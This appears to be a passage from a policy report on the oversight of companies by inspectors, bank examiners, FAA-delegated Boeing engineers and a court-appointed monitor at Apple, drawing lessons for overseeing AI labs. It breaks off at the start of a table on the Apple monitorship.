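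There had been signs of corrosion for years. Leaking boric acid leaves a white crust, which turns reddish brown when the acid corrodes steel. Plant staff recorded rust-coloured deposits on the lid during a refuelling shutdown in April 2000. The NRC's inspector general later found that a resident inspector had seen the plant's report of the deposits but had not recognised its importance. Rust particles were also clogging the filters in the plant's air monitors, so workers had to replace them far more often than usual. The inspectors knew about this too, but nobody at the NRC connected the signs in time.

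The NRC had another chance in autumn 2001, after inspections found cracked nozzles at similar reactors. Its staff drafted an order that would have required Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, resisted, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the agency. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion.

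FirstEnergy also admitted in 2006 that employees had made false statements to the NRC about the condition of the lid and earlier inspections, and it agreed to pay $28 million. Good access should help inspectors catch such statements by comparing them with the plant's records. But at Davis-Besse, the inspectors had not understood the evidence they already had, and NRC headquarters hesitated to use its power to shut the plant. A better office or a stronger right of entry would not have fixed those problems.

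## Bank examiners at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs

American bank examiners have wide access, and their agencies can fine a bank or restrict its business. But, as at Davis-Besse, examiners have overlooked evidence they already had, and their agencies have been slow to act on what they found. Two cases from 2012 are unusually well documented. At JPMorgan Chase, executives held back reports and examiners were slow to notice. At Goldman Sachs, examiner Carmen Segarra eventually got documents from the bank, but her superiors rejected her conclusions from them.

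### What examiners may demand and whom they answer to

Two federal agencies keep teams of examiners at JPMorgan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an independent bureau of the Treasury, supervises JPMorgan's national bank, the part of the company that takes deposits. The OCC had about 65 examiners there in 2012, under an examiner-in-charge who reported to senior officials in Washington. The Federal Reserve Board supervises the parent company but delegates the daily work to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose examiners report to managers at the New York Fed. JPMorgan has no say over any examiner's pay or dismissal, although the OCC gets most of its funding from fees paid by the banks it supervises.

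Federal law lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination carries up to five years in prison. In practice, examiners rarely use these powers. They ask for documents, sit in on meetings, receive regular reports and write findings that managers are supposed to act on. Nearly all of this is confidential, because news that regulators are worried about a bank can start a run on it. But confidentiality also means that an examiner whose superiors ignore a finding cannot lawfully make it public.

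### The reports JPMorgan stopped sending

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The portfolio's face value grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of the year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012. These figures come from a Senate investigation cited in *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. The press nicknamed the trader behind the positions the "London Whale". JPMorgan disclosed a loss of $2 billion in May 2012, and by the end of the year the loss had passed $6 billion. The bank still earned $21.3 billion that year.

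The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its findings in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The most open refusal it documented involved a different part of the company, the investment bank, which had been sending the OCC a daily profit-and-loss report. At one point the bank stopped sending the reports, explaining that someone had been leaking data and that, because it didn't know who, it had decided to send out less. The OCC asked for the reports back, and the chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, restored them. By the OCC's account, chief executive Jamie Dimon then raised his voice at Braunstein in a meeting and said he had ordered the halt himself. Dimon thought the OCC was getting more information than it needed.

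A leak is a fair reason to tighten security, but there was no sign that the OCC was the source. The examiners noticed that the reports were missing and got them back by complaining to someone senior, without using any legal power.

The examiners were less alert to the Chief Investment Office. In early 2012 the bank moved that office's results from a monthly management report that the OCC received to a new report that the bank did not send it. The OCC also did not receive some monthly reports checking how the office's traders valued their positions. The examiners did not ask about the missing information until newspapers wrote about the trades in April. A simple list of expected reports, with someone responsible for chasing missing ones, would have exposed the gap within weeks.

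### What the examiners missed

Other warnings did reach the OCC. The Chief Investment Office broke its own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and some of these breaches appeared in reports the examiners had. In January the bank also adopted a new model for estimating how much the office could lose in a day, which cut the estimate roughly in half. The bank notified the OCC, but the examiners did not ask why the risk had apparently halved while the portfolio was growing.

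After the press stories, JPMorgan answered the OCC's questions with general assurances and figures that lumped portfolios together. The examiners at first accepted these answers and treated the matter as closed. They didn't learn how bad the losses were until early May, days before the public did.

In 2010, OCC examiners had told the Chief Investment Office to document its investment decisions better. The office's head, Ina Drew, complained at length to the lead examiner that the criticism was unnecessary. The OCC kept the finding but did not make sure the bank acted on it. Better documentation might not have prevented the losses, but it would have given the examiners a stated strategy to compare with the trades.

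The New York Fed's own team at JPMorgan saw the danger in the Chief Investment Office early. It planned to examine the office's trading in 2008 and its risk management in 2010, and another Federal Reserve team recommended a full examination in 2009. According to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, none of these examinations happened. The financial crisis had stretched the staff, and JPMorgan looked healthier than its rivals, so its examiners struggled to justify more staff. They also never told the OCC why they were worried. Relations between the two teams were poor, and the OCC had once refused to let New York Fed examiners join an examination of the office. The inspector general declined to say that the examinations would have caught the problem.

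In summer 2011, the New York Fed reorganised and replaced all but two members of the team. Neither of those two had worked on governance or market risk at the Chief Investment Office. The portfolio tripled in size a few months later, while the new team was busy with a national test of banks' capital. New York Fed employees told the inspector general that they had learned from the press how significant the trades were.

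Routine rotation causes the same problem on a smaller scale. A senior OCC examiner who joined an established team said it still took about 18 months to get to know JPMorgan. One official suggested staggering departures so that people could pass on what they knew.

### David Beim's report on the New York Fed

In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had failed to prevent the financial crisis. Beim had unlimited access, eight senior staff to help, and a promise that the results would stay secret. A commission investigating the crisis released his 27-page report in 2011 among hundreds of other documents, and the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica later described it.

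Beim concluded that the examiners' own institution was the biggest obstacle to their work. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses. Managers made decisions by consensus, and each round of review softened the findings. Staff who handled relations with a bank sometimes kept specialists away from it. Several people told him that supervisors deferred too much to banks. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

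Beim attributed some of the deference to good manners, since people want to get along with those they see every day. He recommended hiring independent-minded experts, even if some were disruptive, and making willingness to contradict the boss part of annual performance reviews. Dudley thanked him for the report, and Beim heard nothing more from him about it.

Beim's evidence comes from interviews, so it shows what employees believed about their institution but not how many findings managers weakened. Still, the employees were criticising their own employer in a report they expected to stay secret, and had little to gain by exaggerating.

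### Carmen Segarra's finding on Goldman Sachs

Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, joined the New York Fed on 31 October 2011 as one of the new specialists it was placing inside the largest banks. Her specialist manager was Johnathon Kim, but she also had to answer to Michael Silva, who ran the New York Fed's team at Goldman.

Segarra had to determine whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest as of 1 November 2011. Goldman had just had one such conflict, advising the energy company El Paso on its sale while owning a stake in the buyer. Federal Reserve guidance called for firm-wide compliance policies, and Segarra concluded that Goldman had none on conflicts.

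Segarra had a good deal of evidence. A Goldman executive told regulators in December that there was "no one policy per se". Getting the policies of the bank's separate divisions took months and repeated requests, and some were incomplete or dated from after 1 November. Segarra compared them with the policies at Morgan Stanley and Barclays, which were detailed and covered the whole firm. In spring 2012 she presented her conclusion to specialists stationed at other large banks, and nobody disagreed, according to Segarra and another examiner who was there.

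Silva sometimes limited what Segarra could ask. Segarra and a state examiner prepared 65 questions for a meeting with Goldman executives on 25 April. According to ProPublica, Segarra said Silva told her at the last moment to drop the ones about El Paso.

In May a colleague pointed out that Goldman's website had a code of conduct with a section on conflicts of interest. Silva wrote to Segarra that her claim the bank had no policy at all was debatable at best. Segarra replied that the code fell far short of the guidance. It covered employees' personal investments but gave no instructions about conflicts arising from the bank's own deals. Two compliance experts who read the code for ProPublica agreed with her but declined to be named.

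Silva and his deputy then spent 40 minutes trying to change Segarra's mind. Silva asked why they couldn't "just say they have basic pieces of a policy" and add that Goldman had to improve it dramatically. This was a reasonable way to describe the facts, and would still have criticised the bank. Segarra would not sign it. She offered to go through her evidence with anyone, and said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her finding. About a week later, on 23 May, Silva dismissed her. He said the New York Fed was no longer confident that she could avoid putting her own judgement above everyone else's.

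Segarra's offer would have kept the disagreement on record. If superiors overrule a finding after an examiner files it, the file contains both views, and an inspector general can later ask who was right. The file won't show the disagreement if superiors persuade the examiner to rewrite the finding before filing it.

### The recordings and the New York Fed's reply

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. Several fit Beim's earlier description of the culture. Kim praised her work but told her to sound less certain, and to use "definitely" only when others agreed. After the team questioned Goldman about a deal, one examiner worried that pressing too hard might discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future.

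Silva's response to that deal, with the Spanish bank Santander, suggests he wasn't simply on Goldman's side. Goldman was temporarily holding shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary for a fee, which made Santander's finances look stronger. Silva called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to press Goldman, but the New York Fed's general counsel restrained him. In the dispute with Segarra, he complained that his stand on Santander had damaged his credibility, and that he would now lose again because she insisted there was no policy. He appears to have worried at least as much about his standing with the lawyers above him as about the bank.

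The New York Fed said that it dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, not for raising concerns, and that staff had several ways to appeal when they disagreed. In the recordings she is sometimes blunt or interrupts her bosses, which gives some support to the criticism of her manner, though former colleagues elsewhere praised her conduct. Even if the complaints about her style are fair, the New York Fed's explanation is open to doubt, because the meeting a week before her dismissal was about changing a finding.

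Dudley told the Senate in November 2014 that a Federal Reserve committee with members from beyond New York had fully vetted Segarra's finding and decided that Goldman did have a policy. Segarra never appeared before the committee, and the New York Fed would not say whether its members had seen her evidence.

### Why the lawsuit failed

Segarra sued the New York Fed, Silva, Kim and a third employee in 2013. The New York Fed asked the judge to remove parts of her complaint from public view because they contained confidential supervisory information. The defendants argued that the guidance she had applied to Goldman was only an advisory letter, according to the opinion in *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014). This mattered because the federal whistleblower statute for banking employees covers reports of possible violations of a law or regulation, and ignoring advice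 is not a violation. The judge dismissed the federal claim in April 2014 and declined to consider her state-law claims.

The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in September 2015 in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* The judges also explained that Segarra could not sue the three employees because the relevant part of the statute covers people who perform services for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, and she had not plausibly shown that they did.

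As a result, no court decided why the New York Fed dismissed her. Like the laws that might apply to OpenAI's researchers, the statute left out much of the work it was supposed to protect, because examiners often judge banks against guidance that is not legally binding.

### What regulators changed

The recordings had some effect. Senators held a hearing, and the Federal Reserve Board, prompted partly by Segarra's case, began two reviews of whether examiners' views reached senior officials. Goldman restricted its bankers' personal investments but declined to say whether the El Paso deal was the reason. In 2016 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported that employees' willingness to speak up still varied between reserve banks and between teams and depended heavily on how their managers behaved.

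Regulators also tried to reduce the banks' influence on examiners. The OCC expanded its rotation of examiners after an outside review of its work, and the New York Fed already tried to move people every few years. Both agencies began to base more examiners in their own offices instead of the banks' buildings. This makes examiners less likely to befriend bankers, but it also means fewer chance conversations with employees. Evaluators at AI labs, by contrast, are asking to work inside the labs' offices.

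The Federal Reserve also moved important decisions away from the on-site teams. A committee with members from Washington and several reserve banks now compares the largest banks with one another and approves the main conclusions about each. A local team that has grown close to its bank can no longer decide alone to go easy on it. But the operating part of this committee, which had about 20 members, overruled Segarra. Moving a decision upwards can exclude the person who knows the evidence best, so the committee would work better if an examiner who disagreed had the right to present the evidence in person.

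### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the Fed's supervision of the bank. The review shows what happened to examiners' findings a decade after the London Whale, but it is not a direct test of the changes at the largest banks, because Silicon Valley Bank was smaller than JPMorgan or Goldman and belonged to a different supervisory programme.

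Examiners had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at comparable banks. Six of them, from late 2021, concerned how it would raise cash under stress. In August 2022 supervisors lowered its rating for governance and started preparing an informal enforcement agreement, but they had not delivered it when the bank collapsed seven months later. They did not issue a formal finding on its exposure to rising interest rates until November 2022. By then the bank had changed the assumptions in its own model so that the risk looked smaller, much as JPMorgan's had under its new model.

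Barr concluded that supervisors spent too long gathering evidence and seeking consensus, much as Beim had in 2009. Staff described pressure in the preceding years to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising them, although no written policy required it. Barr blamed this partly on the Federal Reserve's previous leadership. He was reviewing supervision he had run himself since July 2022, and Michelle Bowman, another Board member, called for an independent review. But the dates and the number of open findings do not depend on his opinion of his predecessors, and they show that supervisors saw many of the problems but did not make the bank fix them in time.

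Bowman later took over Barr's supervisory role. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published new principles telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on banks' procedures and paperwork. This could help, because a bank with 31 open findings may put off fixing the few that could cause it to fail. But those findings are often hard to identify in advance. For example, the OCC's 2010 criticism of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was about paperwork.

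## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are supposed to judge as the agency would, but Boeing pays and promotes them. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors are instead paid by the agency that sends them. The Boeing employees are the closest match to what a lab's internal safety staff would be if a law gave those staff a duty to an outside body.

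### How the FAA delegates its work to Boeing

A manufacturer must show that a new aircraft meets federal safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does before anyone can sell it in the United States. Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of its work in making that finding to qualified private people, including the manufacturer's own employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the process at Boeing. The FAA first decides which tasks to keep. For the others, Boeing engineers design a part and prepare the evidence that it complies, and a Boeing employee with delegated authority checks the evidence and decides whether the part complies. The FAA then reviews this work, concentrating on the riskier areas, and certifies the design. Delegated employees can also certify each finished aircraft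 as fit to fly.

While doing delegated work, these employees are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give them enough authority to do this work and make sure their other duties don't interfere with it.

The FAA would struggle to do all the certification work itself. In 2019 its Boeing office had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to oversee some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft better than most outsiders could, and aviation authorities around the world delegate for the same reason. In 2019 the FAA's acting head cited the safety record of US airlines, which had suffered one passenger death in ten years and 90 million flights. That record is impressive, but it depends on many things besides certification. It also excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and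 March 2019, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian.

The FAA meant to delegate certification of well-understood, low-risk designs and stay directly involved with new or safety-critical ones. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the transport department's inspector general.

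### From individual representatives to a company-run unit

Under the older system, the FAA appointed each representative individually. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw their work.

In 2005 the FAA created the organization designation authorization, a form of delegation that it gives to a whole company. Boeing received one in 2009 and from then on appointed and managed the members of its own certification unit, with little involvement from the FAA. Boeing managers and advisers were intermediaries between the members and the agency's technical experts, partly because the experts had been receiving too many enquiries. An international team that reviewed the 737 MAX for the FAA found that members could contact the agency directly only with technical questions about its documented methods. The team concluded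 that this prevented members from communicating concerns freely.

A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives under the older system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. The threat may have been weaker than it felt, because the FAA seldom removed anyone. In one case, it took more than three years to go from first doubting a representative's work to refusing to renew the appointment. Boeing paid the representatives under both systems, so the conflict of interest over pay was not new. But under the company-run unit, the representatives lost regular contact with someone at the FAA.

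### What the FAA did not hear about the 737 MAX

In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after receiving false readings from a single sensor. The House committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. They found several cases in which Boeing's representatives knew something important that the FAA did not:

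- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing employees feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- Between 2015 and 2018 several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. The pilot had found the result "catastrophic".
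- In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments but decided there was no real violation of a requirement.
- In 2017 a representative knew that an alert about disagreeing sensors did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft, although the certified design included it.

Boeing disputes the account of the 2013 episode. It told the committee that its team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that this agreement applied inside the company, and that the same record showed Boeing planning to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the older system.

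None of these cases involves a manager threatening a representative. Some representatives raised concerns, but with Boeing colleagues, who explained them away. No rule specifically required the representatives to tell the FAA. A representative under no pressure could have made the same mistake by checking only whether the design met the written requirements. An AI lab could have the same problem if its safety staff had to certify only that a model had passed a fixed list of tests. They could do so honestly without mentioning a danger the tests didn't cover.

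Boeing responded to the report that change was hard but that it was dedicated to doing the work. The FAA said that it would learn from the crashes but that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

### Evidence of pressure

A survey that Boeing carried out in November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification, provides better evidence of pressure. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 members of the unit took part, and 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Of those, 80% had perceived it more than once. Some 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules, and the confusion of being both an FAA representative and a company expert.

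Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee in October 2019 that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. He said competitive pressure never took priority over safety. The chief engineer, John Hamilton, said Boeing regularly trained managers on how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme knew about the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

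The 39% figure does not show how often pressure changed a finding. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and "potential" undue pressure could mean anything from a threat to an impatient email. But Muilenburg's 97% figure does not address the more worrying result, because an employee can know how to report a manager and still be afraid to do it.

The inspector general had warned about the system for years. In late 2011 he reported that company-run units had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who worked on its behalf, and that the agency had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce the new rules. In 2015 he found that the FAA had no thorough way of deciding how many overseers it needed. Its inspectors often found paperwork errors instead of problems that could endanger an aircraft. His office later reported that the FAA had sent Boeing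 letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on unit members, according to Claims Journal (2020).

Representatives who took a concern to the FAA could also be overruled there. The House committee found that senior FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example on the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee wrote that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the staff responded, so the survey may overstate the discontent. The complaint nevertheless resembles what New York Fed examiners told David Beim in 2009.

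Boeing's board was not a reliable alternative. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory who was not acting for the FAA, warned the head of the 737 programme in summer 2018 that schedule pressure and exhausted workers were endangering safety, and recommended pausing production. After the first crash, he wrote to every director on 19 February 2019 and received no reply. The second crash came less than three weeks later. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash, but the directors could not have known that when they failed to answer him.

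### A retaliation charge that the FAA dropped

In August 2020 the FAA proposed penalties of $1.25 million against Boeing (FAA, 2020). It alleged that managers had put undue pressure on the agency's representatives at Boeing's South Carolina plant or interfered with their work, and that Boeing had structured the certification unit improperly.

The FAA and Boeing settled in February 2021. Under the FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022), Boeing agreed to pay $1,217,854. After further reviewing whether the evidence was adequate, the FAA dropped the charge that Boeing had retaliated against a manager in the unit for reporting undue pressure, which reduced the payment by $33,333. Boeing said the outcome was fair and took account of its continuing improvements in safety and compliance, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Fines Boeing $6.6 Million Over Safety Pact Noncompliance,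 Enforcement Cases* (2021).

The retaliation charge may have been wrong. But the FAA could not prove it even with access to the company and its own lawyers, which suggests how hard it would be for a single employee to prove retaliation. If $33,333 was the usual penalty for retaliation, a company of Boeing's size had little financial reason to avoid it. The settlement let the FAA count the remaining violations against Boeing in future cases, where a bad record can justify a heavier penalty.

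### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large passenger aircraft to interfere with work the regulator has delegated to members of the company's Organization Designation Authorization unit. PolicyRisk's *Interference with the Duties of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members* explains that the supervisor can be fined for each violation and that unit members must promptly report interference.

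The Act also requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects for its unit and to assign agency staff to advise them. Neither the company nor the agency may bar unit members and FAA staff from talking to each other. No comparable law protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR at OpenAI.

| | Individual representatives | Company-run unit before the Act | Company-run unit under the Act |
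|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement | Boeing, with FAA approval |
| Contact with the FAA | Regular, with an assigned contact | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers | Direct |
| Who pays Boeing's employees | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing |

Congress left the company in charge of these employees' pay, and the law's definition of interference does not directly address pay. FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* lists two forms. One is "blatant or egregious" statements or behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to improperly influence the member. The other is giving a member duties that conflict with the delegated work. A manager who shouts at an engineer to sign a form clearly breaks this rule, but one who says nothing and gives the engineer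 a slightly smaller raise than everyone else eight months later probably does not.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

The Act also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and certification unit. The panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. The FAA released the panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, in February 2024.

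Boeing had already set up an online system for confidential reports, called Speak Up, in 2019, and unit members could use it to report undue pressure. In 2021 it separated the management of the unit from the design engineers and business divisions. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser to whom unit members could take their concerns. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation.

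The panel also found that Boeing could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings, which help decide who goes first when the company cuts staff. Some members said that after they raised concerns, their managers behaved differently towards them or they received assignments they had not asked for. Such changes can have innocent explanations, and the panel did not try to decide individual cases. But a ban on threats and harassment would be least likely to catch this kind of treatment.

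The new reporting line was also partly a formality. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA. If an engineer had refused to approve that supervisor's project, the supervisor could help judge that refusal in the audit. The FAA panel asked Boeing and the agency to consider excluding people outside the unit from these audits.

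Many employees doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's reporting channel, was really anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. But managers who decided pay and discipline could also be assigned to investigate safety reports, including reports from within their own chain of command. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the measures to protect the unit's decisions were working, Boeing did not provide any.

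The panel also criticised the FAA. It heard that FAA managers had in some cases made agreements with Boeing that overruled both a unit member and the agency's own oversight team, without consulting either. It also heard that FAA staff sometimes asked unit members about matters beyond their delegated work, such as suppliers and quality control, and recommended that the agency stop doing this.

That last recommendation can be reconciled with the lesson of the 737 MAX, where representatives knew things the FAA needed to hear, if members are free to volunteer any safety concern but don't have to act as the agency's general informants. Colleagues already hesitated to discuss compliance with unit members for fear it would look like interference. They would probably say even less to someone they thought was reporting everything.

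The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA said it was tracking each one. Two months after the panel reported, SPEEA (2024), the union that represents many Boeing engineers, accused the company of withholding information in a retaliation case involving the certification unit. The union said it fought such cases regularly. SPEEA was arguing its members' side, but its complaint fits what the panel heard in interviews.

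### The 2025 penalties and what followed

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA inspected the factory and a supplier and found hundreds of quality violations.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It made a new allegation that a Boeing employee from outside the certification unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalty and pointed to a safety and quality plan it adopted in 2024 under FAA oversight, according to Michigan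 Public (2025).

If the allegation is right, a Boeing employee pressured a member of the unit about three years after Congress banned interference, while the expert panel was interviewing the company's staff. The member still made the unwelcome finding, so the reforms had not left the unit powerless. But the ban applies only to supervisors, and the FAA described the person who applied the pressure only as an employee from outside the unit. A colleague who isn't a supervisor can pass on pressure from a manager. The FAA proposed to fine Boeing, and no penalty against the employee appears to have become public.

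Boeing paid the full US$3.1 million fine in January 2026 without announcing it publicly, according to Tolomia's *Boeing Paid $3.1M FAA Safety Fine Without Public Disclosure*. Reuters broke the news in *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) on 2 September, when the FAA confirmed the payment. For eight months, unit members had no public sign that Boeing had paid anything for the pressure on their colleague.

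The FAA said it had used its maximum statutory authority, so a tougher fine would have required a change in the law. Senator Richard Blumenthal had criticised such fines as a cost of doing business that Boeing could easily absorb, according to 金融界's *波音今年已向FAA支付310万美元罚款，涉及多项安全违规* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. His criticism is reasonable, because even the $12 million Boeing paid in an earlier settlement, which took effect in 2016, was tiny beside the more than $80 billion in gross profit that the House committee counted for the period when most of those violations occurred.

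The FAA has stronger tools than fines. After the Alaska Airlines incident, it capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month and lifted that limit only in October 2025. It can also take back Boeing's authority to certify finished aircraft, so that Boeing must wait for government inspectors before delivering them. The FAA had restricted that authority for the 737 MAX and 787. In July 2026, it allowed Boeing to certify all aircraft of both types again, after what it called months of data and safety reviews showing steady production quality, 金融界 reports. The agency is keeping extensive monitoring in place, according to Daleo of the aviation magazine *FLYING*. Its inspectors will need to watch what happens to unit members who refuse to sign, as well as check the aircraft that unit members approve.

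## Overseers imposed on Apple and Twitter by legal order

The overseers at Apple and Twitter got their authority from legal orders that the government obtained after accusing each company of breaking the law. Neither company needed a licence to sell e-books or run a social network, whereas Boeing cannot sell an aircraft without the FAA's approval. A company that defies a legal order risks fines or contempt proceedings, but the White House Accord for AI labs carries no penalty. Apple fought its overseer in court almost from the start. Twitter agreed to its order, but Elon Musk bought the company five months later and soon tried to get rid of the order.

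### How Apple came to have a monitor

In July 2013, after a trial, federal judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. The Justice Department and 33 states asked for an external monitor, an outsider who checks that a company is carrying out a court's order. Cote wrote in *Opinion & Order* (2014) that she would have preferred not to appoint one. She had invited Apple to show that its own compliance programme made a monitor unnecessary, but Apple offered few details and, in her view, no contrition.

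Cote gave the monitor a smaller role than the government wanted. She set a term of two years, with possible extensions, after the government had proposed ten and then five. The monitor would judge Apple's antitrust policies and training, not whether the company was obeying the law. If he came across evidence of a violation, he had to pass it to the Justice Department and could not investigate it further himself.

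Within those limits, the monitor had broad powers. He could interview any Apple employee on reasonable notice, with the employee's lawyer present, and could inspect and copy any document. Apple was not allowed to impede him. If it objected to something he did, it had ten days to tell the government, and could go to the judge if that did not resolve the objection. The government side nominated the candidates and approved the monitor's fee, which Apple paid. In October 2013 Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department.

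### The dispute over interviews and fees

Six days after his appointment, Bromwich asked for meetings with Apple's directors and senior executives in about four weeks' time. Apple's representative replied that they were very busy and that there was "a lot of anger" in the company about the case. On his first visit, in November, Bromwich got two one-hour interviews. Apple sent its first documents three days later. By mid-January he had received 303 pages and spent 13 hours interviewing 11 people, seven of them lawyers.

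Apple had several objections. Cote had ordered Bromwich to assess the company's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, so Apple argued that interviews before January were premature. He had written directly to chief executive Tim Cook and the directors, urging them to deal with him without going through outside lawyers. He proposed to charge $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee, and billed more than $138,000 for his first two weeks. Apple said that hourly billing gave him a reason to widen and prolong the job. In its request to halt his work, quoted in Steptoe's *Apple Seeks to Stay the Work of Adversarial Antitrust Monitor*, Apple accused him of "a roving investigation" that disrupted the business and put confidential information at risk. Apple (2014) also told the appeal court that it was unprecedented to impose a monitor in a contested case over the company's objection.

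Cote refused to halt the monitorship or remove Bromwich. She explained that the 90 days were for Apple to improve its policies, and that she had expected the monitor to work during that time. She had not known about the dispute until late November because Apple had not brought its complaints to her. Apple argued that Bromwich had shown bias by answering its accusations in a sworn statement, which the Justice Department filed with its own brief. Cote replied that if that counted as bias, a company could escape oversight "by launching a cascade of attacks on the monitor" and then having him disqualified for responding. She sent the fee dispute to mediation, where the two sides apparently agreed on $1,000 an hour.

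### What the appeal court changed

In February, the Second Circuit (2014) also declined to halt Bromwich's work, but it held the government to a narrow reading of his role. He could assess whether Apple's compliance programme was suitable and how the company communicated it to staff. He could request only documents and interviews relevant to that task, and could not investigate whether employees were obeying the law.

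In May 2015 the Second Circuit upheld his appointment again, with some unease, in *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015). The judges wrote that filing his statement alongside the government's brief was "the opposite of best practice". They called the fee arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances", because Apple's opponents approved a fee that Apple had to pay. They also noted that every company Bromwich had monitored before had agreed to monitoring, which left him unprepared for one that had not. Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the ruling but put more of the blame on Apple, which he said "largely sat on its hands" and let its grievances build up instead of using the complaints procedure.

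The arrangement kept Apple from cutting Bromwich's pay, but he earned money for each extra interview. The judges did not find that he had inflated his bills. Even so, if Cote had approved a budget in advance, Apple would have lost one of its better arguments.

### What Bromwich was able to learn

Bromwich (2014), in *Report of the External Compliance Monitor*, wrote that relations improved after the February ruling, when Apple named a new in-house contact and changed the outside lawyers who dealt with him. He received most of the written material on 26 February 2014, after two more orders from Cote and more than four months into his two-year term.

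A year later, Bromwich (2015) said in *Third Report of the External Compliance Monitor* that Apple had returned to its earlier adversarial tone and was rejecting his latest interview requests. The table shows what he had obtained by the time of each of his four reports.

| Report | What he obtained | What he still lacked |
|---|---|---|
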